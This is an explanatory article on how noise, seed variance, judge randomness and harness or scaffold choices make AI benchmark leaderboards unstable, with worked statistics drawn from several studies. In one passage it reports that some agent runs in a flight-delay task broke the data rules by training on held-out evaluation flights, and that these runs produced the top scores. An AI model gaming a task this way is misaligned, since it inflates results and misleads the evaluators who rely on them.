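The CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge was a contest for AI agents that help maintain industrial equipment, such as chillers. In the planning track, teams improved how the agent divided up a task, and in the execution track they improved how it carried out a fixed plan. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public leaderboard used only 11 scenarios, each worth about 9.09 points. Four teams tied for first on the planning track with 72.73, equivalent to 8 of the 11 scenarios.

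The final ranking added 11 hidden scenarios and combined the parts as follows:

track score = 0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × t-match

final score = 0.4 × planning score + 0.6 × execution score

The team Smart Maintenance Crew won with 57.002 points, ahead of WaterLevel with 56.775. The least valuable scenarios, the hidden planning ones, were each worth 9.09 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 1.09 points in the final score, so WaterLevel would have won by passing one more scenario of any kind. Third and fourth place were 0.001 points apart.

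The order also depended on the formula. The organizers had left the t-match on a scale from 0 to 1 while the other parts ran from 0 to 100, so it added at most 0.05 points per track. Converting it to the same scale puts WaterLevel first by 0.126 points and swaps third and fourth place. Weighting the two tracks equally also puts WaterLevel first, by 0.398 points. The mismatch in scales is the more serious objection to the official result, because correcting it only gives the t-match the 10% weight it appears to have in the formula.

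Patel and colleagues then tried 80 combinations of track weights and t-match scales. The official winner came first in 44% of them, and the average rank correlation with the official order was 0.61. But some combinations are extreme and ignore a whole track, so the 44% isn't the probability that the best team won.

The hidden scenarios were a more direct test of whether the public ranking would hold on new items. On the planning track, public and hidden scores correlated at 0.69 across 20 teams. On the execution track, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams. Patel and colleagues conclude that the public scores carried no information about hidden performance, but 13 teams are too few to support that conclusion. By the usual approximation, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.45.

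### Worst-case deletion and sampling error

A worst-case deletion shows that the order depends on a few results, but not that the order is wrong. It also doesn't show that those results would drop out by chance, because the search picks them for their effect on the order. A confidence interval instead estimates how much the gap in scores would vary if evaluators collected a new sample of the same kind.

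If the leader's margin stays the same as a share of the votes, collecting more votes makes the lead more statistically significant but doesn't change the share of votes that must be deleted to reverse it. Suppose that two models meet in N votes and the leader's margin is a share g of those votes. Reversing the order takes about gN deletions, which is a share g of the data for any N. The standard error of the margin is about 1/√N, so the lead equals about g√N standard errors, which increases with N.

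| Votes | Result | Deletions needed | Share of votes | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 to 45 | 11 | 11% | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 502,000 to 498,000 | 4,001 | 0.4% | 4.0 |

The small contest passes a 1% deletion test even though its lead could easily be luck, while the large one fails even though its lead is very unlikely to be luck. In this simple case, a 1% deletion test and a 95% confidence interval require the same margin at about 38,000 votes. The confidence interval requires a larger margin below that number, and the deletion test does above it.

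Huang and colleagues also deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes in each of 100 trials, and the leader stayed first in only 77 of them. Deleting a random 1% typically moves the gap between two models by about a tenth of its standard error. Since this changed the leader 23% of the time, the lead was only about 0.07 standard errors. An ordinary confidence interval would also have shown that the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, were practically tied.

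On all the other leaderboards, the leader stayed first in all 100 random deletions. This is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, because each deletion changes the scores so little. A lead of a quarter of a standard error, which is far from significant, would survive all 100 deletions about half the time.

It is also much easier to disrupt the order of two models than to clearly establish the opposite order. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated their search but required the overtaking model's confidence interval to lie entirely above the other model's, it took 13 times as many changes on average. For 22nd place on Chatbot Arena, the number of deletions rose from 2 to 19.

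A search for influential votes will tend to find upsets, because upsets have the largest effect on the scores. The two odd votes against GPT-4-0125-preview are therefore weak evidence that it deserved first place. Removing only the upsets that hurt one model is biased in its favor. Removing the other model's worst losses as well would push that model's score back up.

Unlike standard bootstrap intervals, worst-case deletion doesn't assume that votes are independent, which is an advantage because one person may cast many of them. It is also informative when somebody may be choosing votes to change the ranking. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred planted votes, among 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking.

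The deletion count has no benchmark for how small it would normally be. Even a dataset with nothing wrong with it has a most influential set of results. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) addresses this for linear regression, the standard method of fitting a line to data. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to calculate how influential that set would be by chance. In one illustration, a single point that visibly tilts the line has a p-value of 0.04, so chance alone would produce a point that influential about one time in 25. A comparable test for Bradley–Terry scores could distinguish a leaderboard with a few strange votes from one with a close race at the top.

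## Repeating identical runs to measure seed variance

To find out whether a system would pass the same items again, evaluators have to run the test at least twice, because deleting items from one set of results can't show this. Even one repetition is informative. The invented systems A and B disagreed on 40 of 500 tasks. In a second run, both systems would repeat their results on all 40 if each is perfectly consistent, but on only about 10 if the two are identical and each has an even chance of passing 80 of the tasks.

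### Which items make a score move

Suppose a system solves item i with probability pᵢ on any one run. Its result on that item is 1 or 0, which has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). In an average over n items, each result counts for 1/n of the score, so its variance counts for 1/n². If results on different items are independent, the variances add up:

seed variance of the score = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n²

An item that the system always or never solves adds nothing to the variance between runs, because pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is zero. An item with a 50% chance of being solved adds the most, 0.25/n². A 90% chance adds 0.09/n², and a 99% chance only about 0.01/n². Nearly all the variance therefore comes from items that the system can solve, but not reliably.

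*CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Two tasks caused all the variation in scores between runs. The model fully completed each of them in four of the five runs. Of the other 48 tasks, it fully completed 42 every time and never fully completed six, and its partial credit on those tasks didn't vary either.

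Four of the runs scored 91.62% and one scored 87.62%. Each task is worth 2 points, so the 4-point gap means both failures happened in the same run. If each task has an 80% chance of passing and failures are independent, the formula gives a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the failures always coincided, it would be 1.6, or 1.8 with the usual small-sample correction, and Aggarwal and colleagues report 1.8. If two tasks each fail once in five runs independently of each other, the failures land in the same run 20% of the time, so the coincidence is no evidence of a common cause.

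Those two tasks could have decided Astra's place on the leaderboard. With any of its four better runs, Astra would have tied for the highest score of all 56 configurations tested, but with the fifth it would have tied with Claude Opus 5, four points lower.

GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, was much less consistent on AgentLens, a benchmark for coding assistants. Each agent attempts 16 scenarios, once with a neutral simulated user and once with a bad-tempered one, which makes 32 items. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran the model five times and recorded how often it passed the automatic checks on each item.

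| Runs passed | Items | Contribution to Σ p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 of 5 | 3 | 0.48 |
| 2 of 5 | 5 | 1.20 |
| 3 of 5 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 5 of 5 | 15 | 0 |

Half the benchmark's items, 16 of 32, contribute to the variance, although Podivilov and colleagues describe it as concentrated in a small set of unstable items. The nine items that the model passed two or three times do account for about two-thirds of it. The item variances sum to 3.28, so the pass rate has a standard deviation of √3.28 / 32, or 5.7 points (6.3 with a correction for having only five runs).

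AgentLens ranks systems by a quality index, the average of the pass rate and five scores from an AI judge. A 6-point change in the pass rate moves the index by 1 point, so the index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points over the five runs. But if other models vary as much, the gap between single runs of two models has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash leads V4 Pro by 0.7 points (64.8 to 64.1), about half that.

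### Sixty thousand attempts at coding tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the largest of these studies, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent tries to fix real problems in open-source software. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds to make six agents, then ran each agent ten times at its usual temperature and ten times at temperature 0, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token (a word or part of a word), and at 0 the model should always pick the most likely one.

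Across the 12 conditions, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation for any of the six agents, and for half of them it was above 1.5 points. Runs can still differ at temperature 0 because rounding errors in the hardware depend on details such as how a server groups requests, and a tiny difference can change which token is most likely. Temperature 0 can also make an agent worse. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same scaffold.

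In the formula, seed variance for a given average score S is highest when every task has the same chance of success, so with independent tasks the standard deviation can't exceed √(S(1 − S)/n). Qwen3-32B averaged 22.3% in one condition, which gives a limit of 1.9 points. Its measured standard deviation was 1.8, which is suspiciously close to the limit because real tasks differ in difficulty. The figure may be high by chance, since ten runs measure a standard deviation only to within about 25%, or something may have affected whole runs at once.

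The same limit allows less variation in the scores of strong systems. At a score of 95% on 500 tasks, the limit is just under 1 point. But the gaps between leading systems usually shrink too as scores approach 100%.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs with the same setup token by token and found that the first difference typically came within the first 1% of the record. For DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold, the median position was the 5th token at the usual temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. Each token influences all later ones, so a trivial difference can grow. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a task from the Django web framework had the same first 93 tokens, after which one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched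 the whole directory and succeeded.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to be less stable because small differences have more time to grow. That may be true, but runs that take different paths can still reach the same result. On one spreadsheet task in CUA-Speedrun, GPT-6 Astra took between two and seven batches of actions and received full credit in all five runs. Seed variance depends on how often runs end with different results, and an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can reach the same answer by many paths.

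### When one failure causes others

Treating items as independent is reasonable for SWE-bench Verified, where each task starts afresh. The assumption fails on Web-Bench, which has 50 web-development projects of 20 tasks each, because an agent that fails a task twice skips the rest of the project.

In *WatchPoint*, Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) used Web-Bench to test a tool that gives a coding agent feedback after a failed first attempt. Since the tool plays no part in first attempts, they treated the first attempts with and without it as two equivalent runs of the same model at temperature 0. The two runs had different results on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%).

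Yang and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call these differences pure noise. Feedback that helped the agent pass a task on its second attempt also let it continue to later tasks, so the feedback could affect first attempts on those tasks. The projects where they had switched the tool off provide cleaner evidence. On one of them, the agent passed 10 of 20 tasks within two attempts in one run and none in the other.

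The causes appear mundane in their logs. Sometimes the agent contacted a server that was still starting, or a command hit its 60-second limit in one run but not the other. Because an early failure can make the rest of a project fail, such accidents make the total score vary more than the formula for independent items predicts.

### How many runs a gain needs

If the standard deviation across identical runs is 1.5 points, the scores of two identical agents run once each will differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about one time in six. A developer who runs an agent ten times and reports only the best score gains about 2.3 points on average.

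More runs reduce the problem, and a power calculation shows how many are enough. If σ is the standard deviation of a single run, the gap between two agents' averages over n runs each has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain Δ at the 5% significance level, Δ must be about 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach significance, and the other 0.84 are a margin for bad luck. Solving for n gives

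n ≈ 2 × 2.8² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 16 (σ/Δ)²

The table gives the number of runs per agent that Bjarnason and colleagues calculated for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their study.

| True gain | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. Detecting a 1-point gain with 36 runs of each agent takes 36,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, more than half as many as in the entire study. The single-run entry applies only if σ is already known, because one run isn't enough to estimate it.

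The calculation also shows that finding unstable tasks takes far fewer runs than measuring a small lead. In the example of A and B, one repetition would expose the 80 coin-toss tasks, but with that much randomness, detecting a true lead of 0.8 points would take about 20 runs of each system.

A benchmark with a single task has no other tasks to average over, so the noise is much larger relative to the differences between systems. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each finished program by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They ran each of six scaffold-model pairings 52 times.

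The average scores of the six model-scaffold pairings, excluding runs that broke the task's rules, spanned 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation within one pairing (0.0107). When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared three-run averages for pairings with the same model, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling two scaffolds apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

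The same experiment could detect a larger difference. Moving to a bigger model from the same family raised the average by 0.0091, which was 7.1 standard errors from zero with about 150 runs of each model. But the smaller model still scored higher in 28% of comparisons between single runs of each.

### pass@k and pass^k

An average success rate of 50% can describe two different agents. One may always solve the same half of the tasks, while the other has an even chance on every task. On 500 tasks, the first agent's score has no seed variance, and the second's has a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

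Two measures distinguish them. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs solves a task, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. For a task with success probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

and a benchmark reports the average over its tasks. With k = 5, the consistent agent scores 50% on both. The coin-tossing agent scores 97% on pass@5 and 3% on pass^5. At k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate, pass@1.

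Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate the measures from m recorded runs of which c succeeded. They count how many of the possible sets of k runs contain at least one success, or only successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. If four of five runs succeeded, every pair of runs includes a success, so pass@2 is 100%. Six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%.

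*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 12 configurations, each a combination of model and scaffold, on CropChat, a benchmark of 242 tasks reconstructed from real sessions between developers and coding agents. Over three runs, 16.2% of the pairs of task and configuration always passed, 60.9% always failed and 22.8% had mixed results. The table compares the best of these configurations with agents from the other studies.

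| Agent | Benchmark | k | pass@1 | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning | OSWorld, 50 tasks | 5 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | AgentLens, automatic checks | 5 | 72.5% | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| Devstral-2 | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Kimi K3 | CropChat | 3 | 39.3% | 57.3% | 23.8% |
| DeepSWE-preview | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |

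The choice of measure can change the order of two systems. In the same scaffold on CropChat, GPT-5.6 Terra leads GPT-5.5 by 26.0% to 24.1% on pass@1 and by 16.1% to 12.4% on pass^3, but GPT-5.5 leads on pass@3 by 37.2% to 36.0%. The pass@1 and pass@3 gaps are small enough to be due to chance, though a model that solves more tasks but less consistently could have a real lead on pass@3.

pass@k describes a benefit that users can get only if they can recognize the successful attempt. In the flight-delay study, a set of labeled flights made this possible. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the typical result by 0.0081, almost as much as the entire spread between the six pairings. A few runs were therefore enough to get a better program, though far too few to rank the pairings.

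Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on flights the agents were supposed to use only for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest scores in the study, so Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected rule-breaking runs before choosing the best.

### When averaging protects a ranking

Many leaderboards use an AI model as a judge, and its verdicts can also change between identical runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how much this affects rankings. Four judges at temperature 0 compared the answers of ten candidate models with those of a fixed reference model. All four judged the same stored answers ten times on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, and three also did so on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.

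The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and any two runs disagreed on 4.9% of them. But the overall results hardly changed. For all four judges, the same model came first in all ten runs, and no candidate switched between beating and losing to the reference model overall. With Gemini as the judge, the top three and the top five also contained the same models in every run.

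Averaging explains this. Two runs disagree on an item with probability 2p(1 − p), so if D is the average share of items on which two runs disagree, the seed variance of a score is D/(2n). For two systems with the same D, the standard deviation of the gap between single runs is

√(D/n)

Unlike D, the share of items that ever change grows with the number of runs, so it is hard to compare across studies.

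| Test | Items | Two runs disagree on | Standard deviation of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, Arena-Hard | 500 | 4.9% | 1.0 points |
| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld | 50 | 1.6% | 1.8 points |
| 12 configurations, CropChat | 242 | 15.2% | 2.5 points |
| GLM-5.1, AgentLens automatic checks | 32 | 25.6% | 8.9 points |

Averaging preserves the order of two systems if the gap between them is well above the figure in the last column. GPT-6 Astra is far more consistent on individual items than Gemini is as a judge, but the gap is noisier because there are only 50 tasks.

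Averaging doesn't keep nearly tied models in the same order across runs. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 4 Maverick beat the reference model 39.6% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B beat it 39.3%. The standard deviation of the gap is about 0.8 points, so we would expect the order to reverse in about a third of runs. With Gemini as the judge, it reversed in four of ten runs.

Even a very consistent judge can reorder models whose scores are close enough. Any two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on only 0.13% of Arena-Hard comparisons, but the set of top five models differed in at least 36% of pairs of runs because two models were nearly tied for fifth place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed with itself about as often as Gemini did, and its top three differed in more than half of the pairs.

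These results are strong evidence that a judge's randomness rarely changes a clear lead. They are weaker evidence about complete evaluations, because Ayyagari kept the candidates' answers fixed. If the candidates had answered the prompts again each time, their own seed variance would have added to the judge's.

### Luck in the choice of items

With enough runs, a system's average approaches its true success rate on the benchmark's items, but repeating runs doesn't show whether those items happened to suit the system. Wang's two models that never change their answers would have the same 2-point gap in every repetition.

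Repeating runs of a real agent can leave more uncertainty than it removes. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in one scaffold, with a seed standard deviation of 1.1 points. Averaging ten runs reduces that to about 0.35 points. But if the 500 tasks are a random draw from a larger population, the choice of tasks adds a standard error of about 1.9 points. Much of this error cancels out when two similar agents attempt the same tasks, but rarely all of it.

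Ayyagari separated the effects of the judge's randomness and the choice of prompts on the nine pairs of neighbors in each ranking of ten models, and counted a pair as unresolved if its order reversed in more than 5% of simulated repetitions. On Arena-Hard, the judge's randomness alone left three or four pairs unresolved, depending on the judge. Redrawing the prompts with a bootstrap, while averaging out the judge's randomness, left five to seven unresolved, and combining the two sources added at most one more. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, seven pairs were unresolved even though its judgments were almost perfectly consistent.

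In the flight-delay study, new test data changed the results in a way that repeated runs had not revealed. The original scores came from 2006 flights, the same year as the data the agents had used to evaluate their programs. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same programs on a million flights from 2007, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code. The bigger model's advantage fell from 0.87 to 0.44 run-to-run standard deviations. One scaffold had gained clearly more than the others from the bigger model on the 2006 flights, but on the 2007 flights its extra gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

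## Changing the harness or scaffold while the items stay the same

Repeated runs under identical settings don't measure the effect of the harness. To measure that effect, evaluators have to change the harness while keeping the models and items the same.

### One exam under 26 harnesses

Parupudi found that one model could score anywhere from 31% to 89%, and recorded which items were responsible. Twelve open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered the same 3,679 four-option questions from four benchmarks, including MMLU.

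Parupudi combined six orders of the answer options with four prompt formats, which differed in their wording and in whether they labeled the options with letters or digits. In these 24 configurations, the model wrote an answer and a program searched it for a letter or digit. The other two configurations used likelihood scoring, in which the evaluator calculates the probability that the model gives to the text of each option as a continuation of the question. The evaluator takes the most probable option as the model's answer, without having the model write anything.

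An item is robust for a model if the model gets it right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26, and config-fragile otherwise. By this standard, nearly all items were fragile. No model answered more than 21.5% of the items correctly under every configuration.

Parupudi took one configuration (letters, original order, written answers) as the reference and compared the 11 pairs of adjacent models in its ranking. On the items that were robust for both models, five pairs had identical results, four differed on a single item, and two had differences that canceled out. In the ten pairs with a gap in overall score, config-fragile items accounted for an average of 95.7% of the gap. For example, gemma4-31b led llama3.3-70b by 176 items, only one of which came from the robust items. Parupudi concludes that the robust items can't establish the order of adjacent models.

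The 95.7% is about what we would expect if the gap were spread evenly over all the items, because only 72 to 336 items per pair, an average of about 4% of the benchmark, were robust for both models. The 95.7% is also an average that counts a 3-item gap as much as a 300-item one. But when Parupudi pooled all the gaps, the other items' share rose to 99.7%, so the robust items do contribute less than their proportion of the benchmark.

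But the way they were selected makes that likely. Two models can differ on a jointly robust item only if one is right all 26 times and the other is wrong all 26 times. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of answering an item correctly in each configuration and another has a 60% chance. If the configurations were independent, the better model would have about a 6% chance of being right all 26 times, but the other would have only about a 1 in 20 billion chance of being wrong all 26 times. A large difference in ability would therefore not show up on the robust items. Adding more configurations could only make the robust set smaller.

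The number of configurations that reverse a pair is more informative, because it uses all the items.

| Pair in the reference ranking | Reference lead | Configurations that reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| gemma4-12b over qwen3-14b | 0.1 points | 21 of 26 |
| llama3.1-8b over mixtral-8x7b | 1.3 points | 19 of 26 |
| qwen3-4b over gemma4-e4b | 4.8 points | 12 of 26 |
| gemma4-31b over llama3.3-70b | 4.8 points | 8 of 26 |
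| qwen3-32b over qwen3-4b | 5.2 points | 1 of 26 |
| mixtral-8x7b over llama3.2-3b | 8.2 points | 0 of 26 |

Switching to another configuration reversed the order of 29% of the 66 model pairs on average. Small leads reversed most often, but a lead of about 5 points could be fairly safe or not safe at all.

### Which models can finish first

Four of the 12 models came first under at least one configuration. Gemma4-31b won 16 configurations, with a median lead of 181.5 items, and qwen3-14b won eight, with a median lead of 98.5. Llama3.3-70b won one likelihood configuration by one item, and mixtral-8x7b won another by three. Mixtral-8x7b lost its only win when Parupudi left out TruthfulQA, one of the four benchmarks. The experiment is strong evidence that an ordinary choice of harness can change which of these models comes first, but it gives little support for treating llama3.3-70b and mixtral-8x7b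 as serious contenders.

Which of the two main winners came first depended largely on how the answer options were labeled. gemma4-31b won all 12 configurations in the two simplest letter formats, and qwen3-14b won all six that used digits. However, qwen3-14b won with scores of only 60% to 63%, compared with 80% in the reference configuration. Numbering the options can hardly have made the questions that much harder.

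A more likely explanation is that the program often failed to find an answer. It stopped each model after eight tokens and marked any reply without a recognizable label as wrong. The reference prompt told the model to answer "with the letter only", while the digit prompt ended with "Answer (1-4):", so a model that started with an explanation could reach the limit before giving its answer. Parupudi recorded how often the program found no answer but didn't separate these cases from wrong answers in the results. The digit rankings may therefore partly measure how briefly a model replies.

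Parupudi also compared the three kinds of change by counting the questions that a model got right under every variant of one setting. On average, the models got 75% of questions right in the reference configuration. They got 60% right in all six option orders, 40% in all four prompt formats, and 31% with all three scoring methods (written answers and two likelihood versions). They got only 11% right under every combination. Changing the scoring method caused the largest drop for nine of the 12 models, even though it had the fewest variants.

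That comparison changes the task as well as the scoring, because the likelihood prompts never list the options, so a model has to judge each one without seeing the others. Likelihood scoring moved mixtral-8x7b from 11th place to first or second and gemma4-31b from first to ninth or tenth.

Fragile items also tended to be better at separating strong models from weak ones. The correlation between an item's discrimination and the share of models for which it was fragile was 0.28 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.30). The 100 most discriminating items were fragile for 96% of models on average, against 85% for all items. The relationship is modest and partly unavoidable, because an item that every model always gets right can be neither discriminating nor fragile. It still matters for benchmarks that keep only their most discriminating items.

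### Reading the answers correctly

The program that reads the answers can change a score greatly even when the answers stay the same. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one saved set of answers scored between 54.6% and 90.4%, depending on which of three extraction rules was used. In a separate test on MMLU, three suitable configurations gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. A fourth gave 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it looked for the answer letter at a position where the prompt format didn't reliably put it.

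Better grading removes much of the instability. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested models with 12 prompt templates. They graded the models with the usual automatic method (likelihood scoring for multiple-choice questions) and with an AI judge that compared each written answer with the correct one. The table shows the average rank correlation between prompts for the same four open-weight models.

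| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With only four models, swapping one pair of neighbors lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so these numbers are rough. The improvement is large on all three benchmarks, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the order still depended heavily on the prompt. Human graders also checked one model's answers to 50 of those questions under all 12 prompts. The answers were all right or all wrong for only 52% of the questions, so the prompts must have changed some of the answers themselves.

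Model rankings can stay consistent across prompts without an AI judge. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the ordinary grading program recognized equivalent expressions, and its rankings of seven models had an average correlation of 0.96 across prompts, about the same as with the judge.

When a language model judges the answers, its prompt is also part of the harness. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared four models under five wordings of the judge's prompt. Between wordings, 43% of the models' positions changed on a reading-comprehension test, while none changed on MT-bench.

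Rankings can also stay partly the same when the prompt changes. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector work, tested 15 models with three prompt variants. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. The top and bottom groups stayed separate, but models in the crowded middle often changed places. But *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found much larger changes when it tested seven models that answer questions about images with 48 prompt formats. On one dataset, one model ranged from the top to near the bottom, even though the evaluation corrected for the order of the options.

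These results don't show how fragile the rankings of today's frontier models are. Parupudi's models had no room to reason before answering, whereas evaluators usually let frontier models work through a problem and then grade the final answer, which could make the answer easier to read. However, the top-ranked model in the grid had the widest range of scores, so being a strong model did not guarantee stable scores.

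### Swapping an agent's scaffold

For agents, evaluators also have to choose a scaffold, and some published differences between scaffolds are larger than those between leading models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks, on which the six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other in a standard scaffold. Grok 4 gained 14 to 16 points on SWE-bench Verified when its developer's own scaffold replaced a public one.

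Most comparisons of this kind run each combination of model and scaffold only once, so they can't separate the scaffold's effect from seed variance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) on SWE-bench Verified tasks and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, the result changed on a median of 13% of tasks, both when they switched the scaffold and when they reran the same one.

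No scaffold was consistently best. The researchers compared each pair of scaffolds on four models, using the 445 other tasks they could score. In eight of the 12 comparisons, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. The main exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. Its responses often hit the output limit, and OpenCode did not let it continue.

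The four models ranked in the same order on these tasks in all three scaffolds, but some models changed rank on the 45 hardest tasks. The table shows the average number of tasks solved per run by the three models that ranked first or second in at least one scaffold.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.3 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27 |
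| HY4-Preview | 23.5 | 25 | 22.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was far ahead in every scaffold. HY4-Preview came second in mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek came second in OpenCode, and they tied in Claude Code. The 4.5-task differences between these two models come from two runs of each model in each scaffold on 45 tasks, so they could be due to chance. If they are real, which of the two is better depends on the scaffold.

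### Separating the sources of variance

Like task difficulty, a scaffold doesn't change the ranking if it affects every model equally. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks and found that the task explained 32% of the variance in pass/fail results, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The task's share is much larger than the model's, but it doesn't affect the order of the models.

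Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, turns this idea into a measure of how reliable a ranking is. It treats the tasks and scaffolds in an evaluation as samples from larger populations, then estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each source and from their combinations. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied it to 22 agent benchmarks. For ranking models on one benchmark, the reliability is

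reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(t·s)]

where V is a variance, t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. V(model) measures the differences between models that persist across tasks and scaffolds. V(model × task) is large if some models are unusually good at particular tasks, and V(model × scaffold) is large if some models are unusually good in particular scaffolds. V(rest) covers everything else that affects single attempts, including run-to-run variance. A reliability of 1 means that the measured scores perfectly reflect the lasting differences between models, and 0 means that they don't reflect them at all.

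Suppose the first three variances are all 1 and V(rest) is 3.3. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, the reliability is 1/(1 + 0.02 + 1 + 0.07), or 0.48. Even unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.50, because the scaffold term would still be 1. Running the same 50 tasks in a second scaffold would raise it to 0.64.

When someone is choosing a complete agent, scaffold included, the differences between scaffolds and how well each one suits a model are part of what the evaluator wants to measure. If the scaffolds' average effects and their effects on particular tasks also have variances of 1, the reliability for whole systems with the same 50 tasks is 3/(3 + 5.3/50), or 0.97.

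Real leaderboards follow the same pattern. The table shows results for the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The remaining 13 benchmarks each had too few tasks for this analysis.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Ranking whole systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
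| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for whole systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. The two benchmarks with the most tasks are among the least reliable for ranking models, while CORE-Bench Hard, with only 45 tasks, is the most reliable.

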